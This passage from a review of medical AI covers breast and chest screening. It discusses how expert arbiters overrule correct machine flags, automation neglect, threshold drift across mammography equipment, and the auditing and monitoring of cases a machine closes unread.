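Before arbitration, the first reader or the machine had flagged 44 of the 136 women with interval cancers. The machine alone had flagged about 27% of them. The arbiters recalled only 12 of the 44. Counting interval and next-round cancers together, the machine arm was 73 cancers ahead of the human arm before arbitration and 10 ahead afterwards.

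Arbitration did remove false alarms. The machine had flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbiters overruled it for 2,307 of them. After arbitration, the machine arm was no worse than the human arm on sensitivity or specificity, within the researchers' preset margin of five percentage points.

Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and rose by 22% at the other. Even so, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Replacing the second reader therefore saved work without losing accuracy, but the machine's apparent ability to find cancers earlier almost disappeared.

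### Why the arbiters dismissed correct flags

The arbiters overruled the machine for 93 women who had cancer. The original service had found 13 of these cancers at the same screen, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. For 84 of the women, specialists had recorded where the cancer was, so the researchers could compare its position with the machine's marks.

In 36 of the 84 cases, the machine had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area was right about that area, and nobody knows whether further tests would have found the cancer elsewhere. Some of these flags were probably luck. The machine flagged about 7% of women without cancer, so it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if it could not detect any early signs.

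In another 24 women, the machine had marked only the cancer. These are the clearest examples of experts rejecting a correct mark. In 20 more, it had marked the cancer and other areas, and in the last four it had marked one of several cancers. Extra marks may have made the correct one less convincing. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

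Earlier mammograms also influenced the arbiters. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers but only about half of all arbitrated cases in the machine arm, and for two-thirds of those cancers the arbiters said the earlier images had changed their decision. The arbiters knew that the software did not use earlier images, which gave them a reason to trust their own comparison over its result. GEMINI's reviewers also dismissed many flags because the area had not changed since the last screen, but a slow-growing cancer may also show little change.

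The published percentages suggest a further explanation, that the arbiters could hardly tell the machine's correct flags from its mistakes unless the cancer was one that human readers could see. The machine flagged roughly 105 of the women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbiters overruled it for 80 of them, or about 76%. This is close to the 74% of its false alarms that they overruled. For cancers that the original service had found at the same screen, they overruled only about 4% of its flags.

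Readers who overruled the software when it was right may still have been reasonable to do so. About 93% of the arbitrated cases had no cancer, and the software showed no score or reason for its marks. Only one of the 22 readers had used such a system before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

Warren and colleagues suggest showing the machine's confidence and the type of abnormality it found, letting the machine use earlier images, and giving readers feedback on how its predictions compared with the eventual diagnoses. They also mention sending the cases with the highest scores straight to recall, which would stop arbiters from discarding the machine's strongest findings, but the study did not test this approach. The arbiters' decisions had no effect on patients, and several of the researchers work for Google.

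### Checking a machine's reading or a colleague's

Readers might be less sceptical if the same mark came from a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this in Strasbourg. Two of the researchers behind the review of 13 screening studies helped to run it. Four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms from 220 women. A machine had done the first reading in half the cases, and one of five radiologists had done it in the other half. The second reader knew whether the first reader was a machine or a radiologist in only half of the cases. All the marks looked alike, whatever their source.

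The second readers corrected the machine's errors more readily than human ones. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when that reading came from the machine rather than a person (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this advantage came from rejecting the machine's false alarms. Radiologists corrected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, so they seem to have caught mainly the errors that were easy to recognise.

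Telling the second readers whether a machine or a colleague had read the case first raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% of cases to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that disclosing the machine's role encourages scrutiny. That is plausible, but these figures combine cases first read by a machine with cases first read by a colleague, so some of the benefit could come from knowing the source, whichever it was.

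The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the machine had correctly marked, and none that a colleague had marked. That was roughly one in 12 of the machine's correct findings, which made up about half of the 316 in total. Seven of the 13 dismissals came when readers knew the source of the mark and six when they did not, so prejudice against machines can't be the whole explanation. The machine's marks may have been less precise, or may have drawn attention to fainter cancers. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

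Despite the extra corrections, final accuracy was lower when the machine read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the machine raised more false alarms. The sample was small, came from one centre and included 95 cancers in 220 women, a far higher proportion than any screening service would see. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms. At normal cancer rates, they would have recalled about one woman in five or six. The comparison between machine and human first readings is therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

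Some evidence also comes from live screening. Sossavi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of ScreenTrustCAD, which found that the machine's flags carried less weight in consensus discussions than radiologists' flags did.

### How radiologists weigh a probability

The 227-radiologist experiment that led Rajpurkar to doubt joint reading gives the most detailed account of automation neglect. It is now fairly old, since the first version of the paper appeared in 2023 and the machine was CheXpert, a chest X-ray classifier published in 2019. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the latest analysis, is still useful because it explains why good advice failed to help.

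The radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimated the probability of each of several findings. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the machine's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some read the same cases with and without the machine's probabilities, so the researchers could measure how far each estimate moved. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

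The machine alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the gap between its estimates and theirs by 18%, so they did not ignore it, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the machine gave a finding a probability near zero and fell when it gave an intermediate probability, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the machine lacked, improved their accuracy by about 4%, so they could use additional information.

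Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with a formula based on odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. If a machine's output is six times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, and gives information that the radiologist does not already have, the odds should rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying odds becomes addition:

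log odds after advice = log odds before advice + log strength of the machine's evidence

The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers weighted their own opinion at 0.88 and the machine's evidence at 0.26. In the example, the estimate would rise from 20% to about 32%, not 60%. The researchers define automation neglect as giving the machine's evidence less weight than one's own.

Underweighting the machine's opinion wouldn't by itself make radiologists less accurate. They would adjust their judgments in the right direction but not far enough, and any decision they changed would improve. The harm came from a second error, treating the machine's opinion as independent of their own although both came from the same image.

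Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and the machine then gives 40%. This should make the radiologist less confident, because a machine that had found the shadow equally suspicious would have given a higher figure. But if only 15% of patients have the disease, 40% looks like evidence in favour of it. In the experiment, when the machine's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

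Distrust doesn't seem to explain these errors. The radiologists had learned how well the machine performed and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed at the end considered it inaccurate. If they could learn to combine its output with their own judgment correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist reading with the machine. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that otherwise most cases are better given either to a radiologist alone or to the machine alone.

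*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on how people revise their beliefs after a machine's recommendation, also found automation neglect. Participants gave weight to their own first assessment even though the machine was often more accurate.

### Differences between radiologists

Although the average doesn't show it, 48% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became more accurate with the machine's help. A hospital could offer the machine only to them if it could identify them in advance. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of the same data, by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a more promising result from a 2026 paper by Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

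Large differences also appear in routine care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system as they read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the machine found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heatmap.

Overall, radiologists agreed with 97% of the machine's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. Some radiologists still rejected half of its positive results after years of use, while others accepted nearly all. Length of experience did not explain the difference between radiologists.

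Agreement was highest among radiologists who hovered the cursor over a moderate share of the alerts. Those who hovered over about a quarter of them agreed with 91% of the positive results, compared with 81% for those who hovered over 8% and for those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the machine and those who hovered most were checking it closely.

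The study measured agreement, not correctness, so it can't show whether the fall in disagreement from 30% to 12% was an improvement. Radiologists may have learned that the machine was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the study found that such systems had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. At that accuracy, if 15% of patients had a clot, nearly half of the positive results would be false, and radiologists who rejected only 12% of all positive results would be accepting most of the false ones. This hospital's machine may well have been more specific, but the example shows that a service can't identify automation neglect from the rate of disagreement alone.

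Follow-up scans do not establish whether the machine was right, either. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the machine had not found, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, neither the radiologists nor the machine found a clot on the later scan in 54% of cases. The radiologists may have been wrong at first, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Death rates stayed about the same after the machine was introduced, which is reassuring, but they are too crude a measure to detect a modest change in diagnosis.

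### The machine alone and the machine with an expert

If experts discard enough good advice, the machine may do better without them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial from late 2023 by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, is the best-known evidence from general medicine. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases using the usual reference sources, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

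The interval around that 16-point gap ran from 2 to 30 points, so its size is very uncertain. We also can't tell from the overall scores whether physicians rejected correct answers or asked questions that did not produce them. The two problems need different solutions, since better questions would not help a physician who dismisses the reply. Language models have improved greatly since 2023. In 2025 Topol told RSNA that several recent studies had still not shown the expected benefit from combining them with physicians, though he thought it was too early to be sure. The Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, which showed clinicians serious warnings without waiting for them to ask, had better results.

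*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and machines together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do better than the human and still do worse than the machine. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed the machine.

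The Strasbourg experiment fits that pattern. The machine alone was 74.0% accurate, less accurate than the radiologists, and their review raised accuracy to 80.8%. Expert review can therefore improve a weak machine's results even if it worsens those of a strong one.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 125 doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding on 50 head scans, with and without a machine's advice. Ignoring correct advice harmed their performance more than following wrong advice. Adding marks to the image made them less likely to ignore correct advice, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This result is compatible with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which planted errors misled physicians. Each wrong suggestion may be dangerous, but a good machine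 gives many more correct ones, so experts have more chances to reject correct advice.

### When review helps

Simple arithmetic shows how accurate an expert's corrections must be. Let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the expert corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the expert changes to wrong ones. Review corrects e × d of all cases and spoils (1 − e) × f, so it reduces the number of errors only if:

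e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a machine is wrong on 5% of 1,000 cases and the expert catches 60% of the errors. The expert then corrects 30 of the 50 wrong outputs. If the expert also overturns more than 30 of the 950 correct ones, or about 3.2%, the review adds more errors than it removes. If the machine is wrong on only 1% of cases, the expert corrects six errors, and the break-even point falls to six of the 990 correct outputs, or 0.6%. The 60% figure is plausible because the radiologists in Milan followed wrong advice about 36% of the time when they saw it first, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

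| Machine's error rate (e) | Largest tolerable f if the expert catches 60% of errors | Largest tolerable f if the expert catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The same condition can be written as d ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e. At an error rate of 5%, the expert must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, and at 1%, more than 99 times. An expert who becomes more willing to overrule the machine catches more errors but usually overturns more correct outputs too, so greater willingness alone does not help.

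The Strasbourg results allow a rough test. Machine and human first readings together were wrong in 446 of 1,760 cases. The second readers corrected 213 of these (48%) and changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones (about 5%). They were therefore about nine times as likely to overturn a wrong reading as a correct one. Because so many first readings were wrong, the total number of errors fell to 301. If only 1% of the first readings had been wrong and the second readers had behaved the same way, they would have corrected about eight errors and introduced about 90.

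Experts would probably behave differently with a more accurate machine. The American radiologists rejected fewer positive results as they gained experience with their machine. But if experts overrule a machine less often because they trust it, they may also catch fewer of its errors. A safer way to make review worthwhile is to send experts the cases the machine is most likely to get wrong, which raises e for the cases they see.

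### When one mistake is worse than another

The formula counts all errors equally. If some do more harm than others, a service can multiply each side by the average harm of its errors. The result then depends on whether experts review the machine's "normal" or "suspicious" results.

When experts review examinations that the software has tagged normal, they find missed cancers but also recall women who don't have cancer. In PRAIM, the two experts who read each of these examinations found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 women without cancer. Ignoring the cost of the readings, their review was worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Including that cost would raise the threshold.

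When experts review "suspicious" results, they prevent needless recalls but risk dismissing cancers. The London arbiters prevented 2,307 needless recalls of women the machine had flagged, but also dismissed its correct flags for 93 women with cancer. Their review was better than recalling everyone the machine flagged if dismissing a correct flag is less than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. That limit rises to about 48 times if further tests would have found only the 48 cancers that the machine is known to have marked at least partly correctly.

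These limits apply only to the two machines, their thresholds and the experts who reviewed them. Most of the cancers dismissed in London were diagnosed within about three years, so the harm was delayed diagnosis. The delay would have meant harsher treatment or a worse chance of survival for some women and made little difference for others.

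## Do machine-cleared cases stay safe when conditions change?

When a machine closes a case alone, no arbiter can correct it, so the patient depends on a threshold that someone chose from past cases. That threshold stays the same until someone changes it, but the machine's scores can shift when the X-ray equipment, the image-processing software, the patients or the version of the machine changes.

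### Good ranking, wrong threshold

The area under the ROC curve measures only how well a machine ranks cases: the chance that a randomly chosen person with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose a service closes every case that scores below 20, and new equipment then lowers every score by a third. The ranking and the area under the curve stay the same, but the service now closes every case that would have scored below 30 on the old equipment, including any cancers in that range. If the new equipment doubled every score instead, the service would close only cases that used to score below 10, and experts would have more to read.

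A machine is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. For example, about one in 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 0.1% should have the disease. Calibration can fail even when the equipment stays the same. Among 100,000 women with 600 cancers, a machine that closes 70% of examinations, including 5% of the cancers, would leave 30 cancers unread, or 0.43 per 1,000 closed cases. If cancer were twice as common, the same machine would leave 60 unread, or about 0.86 per 1,000, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity.

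### Google's system in the NHS

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), many of whom work for Google, tested the company's system first on old records and then in working clinics. The records covered 115,973 women at five NHS services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the count included interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen. The system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those.

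Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the machine at 12 London sites belonging to two of the services. It scored 9,266 examinations without affecting anyone's care. It ranked the new cases as well as the old records, with an area under the curve of 0.98 on both when the researchers counted only cancers found at screening. But it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 6.5% in the old records from all five services. The first readers at the two services recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

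After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming for the machine to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader recalled. The share it flagged fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. First readers recalled 4.7% at both, so only one service met the target.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. They had set the thresholds on images about eight years old. Since then, the services had acquired newer equipment and the human readers had become more selective. In the old records, the machine had already flagged 10.9% of examinations from a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those from an older one.

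The researchers adjusted the thresholds by recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. This was reasonable as long as the ranking held. But a machine may also flag more women because more of them have cancer. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the adjustment than before it. A service that always tuned its machine back to a fixed rate would then miss some of the additional cancers.

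### When scores fall instead

Experts are likely to notice a rise in scores because they receive more flagged cases. A fall is more dangerous because it reduces their work, so they are less likely to notice it. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of X-ray equipment. The researchers applied iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores mammograms from 0 to 100, to 22,673 stored examinations. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences, the mean score was 6 on the Philips equipment and about 16 on the other two.

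| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers not flagged | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| The same, per 1,000 unflagged examinations | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Best threshold for that equipment | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Screen-detected cancers not flagged at that threshold | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

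At the shared threshold, closed cases from Philips equipment were about ten times as likely as those from Siemens equipment to contain a cancer that radiologists had found. A manager who saw only the total, 16 unflagged cancers among 115, might not have noticed that 12 came from Philips equipment. A separate threshold for Philips helped but still left eight of its 33 cancers unflagged, so the machine probably also ranked Philips images less accurately. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images, although its licence covered all three makes. They conclude that a service may have to stop using a machine on some equipment. The study included few cancers, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same cases, which makes the separate thresholds look somewhat better than they would in use.

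Scores can also shift without any new hardware. In Aberdeen, where GEMINI later took place, an upgrade to the mammography equipment's software roughly tripled the share of women Mia flagged, while the first readers' recall rate stayed in much the same range. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) put the increase at about fourfold and explain that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. The service needed separate thresholds for images made before and after the upgrade.

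During GEMINI, the Aberdeen service therefore paused all changes to its X-ray equipment. Even so, the machine flagged more women than in the earlier study, and de Vries and colleagues cannot tell whether this was due to chance or to another software change before the trial began. Recalibration might have corrected the increase, but the service had to skip it. An ordinary service could not postpone equipment upgrades for years to keep a threshold valid.

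Results elsewhere are more reassuring. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated double reading with Mia on 275,900 mammograms and found that it was at least non-inferior to ordinary double reading for every make of equipment and every site. But an expert still read every case in that simulation, which limits the harm from a badly placed threshold. Success on several makes also does not guarantee success on new equipment, since Mia's standard threshold flagged nearly half of the women in Aberdeen, which used a model on which nobody had yet tested Mia.

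A national programme would have to test many combinations of mammography model and software version. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems included seven models, each running between two and seven software versions, which makes 36 combinations before counting differences in image processing. Some Siemens systems used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others up to 150%. Five units had Fujifilm equipment, and each processed its images differently. AI screening tools are also trained on images that are several years old, because developers must wait for a later screen to confirm that a woman was healthy.

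Manufacturers also regularly update their approved systems, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study. A new version may need a new threshold even if it ranks cases better.

### Cases the machine cannot read

Machines accept only certain images. Google's system rejects examinations with missing or extra views and those of women with breast implants. It could not process 8.7% of the examinations in the London arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, and Mia could not process 10.4% in GEMINI. The rates were lower in MASAI, where the machine gave no score in 0.7% of examinations, and in the Swiss study, where the machine failed on about 2%, not counting one site whose equipment it could not use until September 2023. Only one of the seven studies in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence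 (AI)* reported on technical failures, and it had none, so it is unclear how typical the British figures are.

Experts still have to read these cases in the usual way. If the machine saves a share s of the readings on cases it can process, and cannot process a share u of all cases, then:

overall saving = s × (1 − u)

A service that hoped to close 70% of its cases would close 63% if the machine could not read one in ten of them. Warren and colleagues calculate that replacing one of two readers would remove 46% of readings instead of 50%. Kelly and colleagues also arrive at 46% across their five services, but the saving in experts' time falls to 32% once they add the extra arbitrations.

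Faults reduce the saving further. In GEMINI, a coding error stopped images from reaching the machine when a mammographer's computer session timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity, which affected 29% of the women who attended. Because of this error and the unreadable cases, the machine assessed fewer than two-thirds of eligible women. At that rate, the 31% saving in GEMINI's main workflow would shrink to about 20%.

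The fault did not put the women in GEMINI at risk, because two experts read every examination. Under rule-out, if the software treated every case without a flag as normal, including those with no result, nearly 5,000 women could have received an all-clear without a person or the software having assessed their images. MASAI's rule of sending cases without a score to two experts prevents this.

### Small groups of patients

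A threshold that is safe on average may be unsafe for a particular group. Kelly and colleagues compared the machine with the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and local deprivation, and found no consistent pattern of harm. At thresholds higher than the services used, the machine flagged somewhat too many Asian women and women in their fifties. Using those thresholds would mean more false alarms for these women, but not more missed cancers.

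The study provides very little evidence about the smallest groups. It included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, of whom 21 had cancer. The machine's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. The 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference, so the result is compatible with serious harm or none. Warren and colleagues had the same difficulty with small numbers. Sensitivity for women examined on Siemens equipment was 5.7 points lower with the machine, but this was a difference of two cancers out of 35.

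Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which they say would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations seems too low. Screening found 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women in their data, so finding 150 to 200 cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. Women of mixed ethnicity made up 1% of the study, so a programme with the same mix would have to screen about two million women to include 20,000 of them.

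Services often fail to record ethnicity, which adds to the problem. The study also left out most women who had no later screen to confirm a normal result, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have excluded the women whom the health service already reaches least. Rule-out makes the question harder still, because a service would want to know how many cancers the machine clears in each group, and those are a small fraction of the group's already small number of cancers.

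### Auditing closed cases

When radiologists read every case, a hospital can compare their reports to find disagreements. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check disappears once a machine reports normal X-rays on its own. The paper proposes that radiologists report a random sample of these X-rays, because waiting for staff to flag mistakes is likely to miss too many.

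The size of the sample depends on how small a miss rate the service wants to confirm. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n re-read cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the machine misses no more than 0.7 cancers per 1,000 closed cases, experts would have to re-read about 4,300 of those cases (3 ÷ 0.0007) and find no cancers. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds per reading, that would take roughly 30 hours.

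| Misses found | Upper bound after 4,300 re-reads, per 1,000 | Re-reads needed for an upper bound of 0.7 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 11,100 |

An audit that allows no misses is hard to pass. Even if the true miss rate were 0.35 per 1,000, half the limit, an audit of 4,300 cases would find no misses only about 22% of the time. A service should therefore decide in advance how many more cases to re-read if it finds one or two misses. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good.

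An audit of 4,300 closed cases would catch a failure like the one on the Swiss Philips equipment, where it would include about nine cancers that experts could see. It would probably not catch a gradual decline. In PRAIM, experts found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the machine had tagged as normal. If that rate doubled, the expected number of missed cancers among the 4,300 cases would rise only from 0.6 to 1.1. A separate audit for each of the 36 British combinations of model and software would take about 155,000 re-reads, and each upgrade would require another audit.

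Re-reading can also find only the cancers that an expert can see. If the expert recognises half of the visible cancers in closed cases, the real upper bound is twice as high. In MAVARIC, the rapid review of closed slides missed every serious case. Experts may look less carefully when they know that the machine has closed a case, so a service would do better to mix the sample, unlabelled, into their ordinary work.

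Many cancers become visible only later. Radiologists had found only about 15% of the cancers in the 70% of Norwegian examinations that the machine scored lowest. The rest were interval cancers, which even a repeat of the radiologists' double reading would miss. Interval cancers can take three years to appear in Britain, and by then the hospital may have replaced its equipment and the manufacturer may have updated the machine.

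### When to return to expert reading

Because cancers are rare and slow to appear, most faster methods monitor the machine's output instead. A service that screens 1,000 women a week will find about six cancers, too few to reveal a change, but it will have 1,000 new scores. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study with chest X-rays, uses cumulative-sum charts. For each finding, the software compares the machine's results with those expected for patients of the same age and sex, and adds up the differences. Random differences mostly cancel out, while a small but persistent shift accumulates until the total crosses a limit. The charts can signal too few findings as well as too many.

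A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a service expects 100 flagged cases a week and starts getting 80. Chance alone often moves the weekly count by about ten, so one low week might not worry anyone. If the chart ignores the first ten missing flags each week and adds up the rest, the total grows by ten a week and reaches an alarm limit of 50 in the fifth week.

Such charts cannot show whether the machine is right, because the totals would look normal if it began to flag the wrong cases at the usual rate. The fixed set of test images that Clauser recommends would reveal a faulty update to the machine, but not a change in the X-ray equipment, because the test images would stay the same. De Vries and colleagues suggest regularly imaging a realistic artificial breast to detect equipment changes.

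Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few practical accounts of monitoring exist. They describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has introduced 17 of its own radiology algorithms since 2019. Even basic record-keeping can fail. The FAMOS researchers could not reanalyse one site's results because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days.

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules" with a named owner and warns that many institutions have no lasting system of monitoring. In pathology, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* suggests acting on predefined triggers such as more missed cancers, repeated quality-control failures or worse results after a change of scanner, stain or model. For a screening service that closes cases unread, the triggers could look like this:

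| Trigger | When the service would know | What it would not reveal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine returns no score | At once | Wrong scores | Experts read that case |
| Someone plans to change the X-ray equipment, its software or the machine | Beforehand | Changes that nobody reports | Experts read all cases affected by the change until local tests support a threshold |
| The share of cases closed leaves its normal range | Within days or weeks | Errors that leave the share unchanged | Experts read all cases from the affected equipment until someone finds the cause |
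| Re-reading finds more misses than the agreed limit | Within weeks or months | Cancers that experts cannot see | The service stops closing cases at that threshold |
| Interval cancers rise among closed cases | After up to three years | Recent failures | Experts review the old images and the service reconsiders rule-out |

The third trigger needs a separate count for each piece of equipment, since a failure like the Swiss one might not show in a programme-wide total. It also needs both a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases the machine closes. A sudden fall in that share means more work for experts, but a sudden rise may mean that the machine is closing cases of cancer.

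All these responses depend on experts being available. A service that uses a machine to close 70% of its cases would need more than three times as many expert readings as soon as it stopped using the machine. If it had already cut expert posts, it would have to delay results or keep using a machine it no longer trusted.

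## What does the division do to the experts?

If a service stops using automated screening, its experts need to read cases as well as they did before it was introduced. They may no longer be able to, because dividing the work changes which cases they see and how much practice they get at reading without the machine.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 Norwegian screening examinations, in which radiologists had found 688 cancers, or 0.69%. If the machine closed every examination it scored from 1 to 5 out of 10, experts would read the other 44,339, and 1.5% of those would contain one of these cancers. If it also closed examinations scored 6 or 7, experts would read 29,042, and 2.3% would contain one.

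Experts would therefore still find nothing wrong in most cases, but the healthy breasts they saw would be those the software had rated least normal. PRAIM's unadjusted figures suggest how much harder the decisions would be. Radiologists in the study recalled about 1.2% of the women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal and about 9% of the others.

### When cancer becomes less rare

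People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the displays, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in one in 100. Other researchers have found that people also detect a smaller share of wrist fractures and of blood clots in the lungs when these are rarer.

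Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working mammography service. Over nine months they slipped 100 old examinations, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary work and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers in the session. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be chance.

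The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and are less willing to call a doubtful case suspicious. If so, a service that closes normal cases should expect fewer misses and more false recalls among the rest, without its experts getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The Boston radiologists did slightly better than this explanation predicts. In the simplest statistical model, a greater willingness to call cases suspicious would have raised false alarms to about 42% for the same gain in cancers found. The radiologists may have looked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. The 20% also comes from only 50 readings, so the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

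The Boston experiment compared prevalences of about 1% and 50%, and no screening service will raise prevalence that far. The miss rate of Wolfe's volunteers fell by 14 percentage points when prevalence rose from 1% to 10%. Closing the lowest-scored 70% of the million Norwegian examinations would raise the share with screen-detected cancer from 0.6% to 1.9%. If radiologists improve at the same rate as the volunteers for each tenfold rise in prevalence, they would then find about a fifth of the cancers they used to miss, more than the 9% needed to make up for cancers in the examinations the machine closes. In the San Francisco calculation by Bernstein and colleagues, the same reasoning gives only about 7% at the 0.05 threshold, where 23% is needed.

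These estimates are rough, and probably optimistic. The volunteers were searching artificial displays, and some of the cancers that radiologists "missed" had not yet appeared at the time of screening. Evans and colleagues thought the rise from 0.3% to 1% in their experiment was too small to affect how the radiologists read. If they are right, a threefold rise caused by rule-out may also have little effect.

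Researchers have also tried raising prevalence on purpose. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated screening task found more targets when researchers added extra ones, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Participants had become more willing to report a target, but their ability to recognise one had not improved.

Knowing that a machine chose their cases may affect how experts judge them. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review of software for brain scans, notes that nobody knows whether radiologists read differently in the long run when they know the software moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. The best evidence on how clinicians respond to a machine's choices comes from an experiment on patients with breathing problems.

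### Withheld advice

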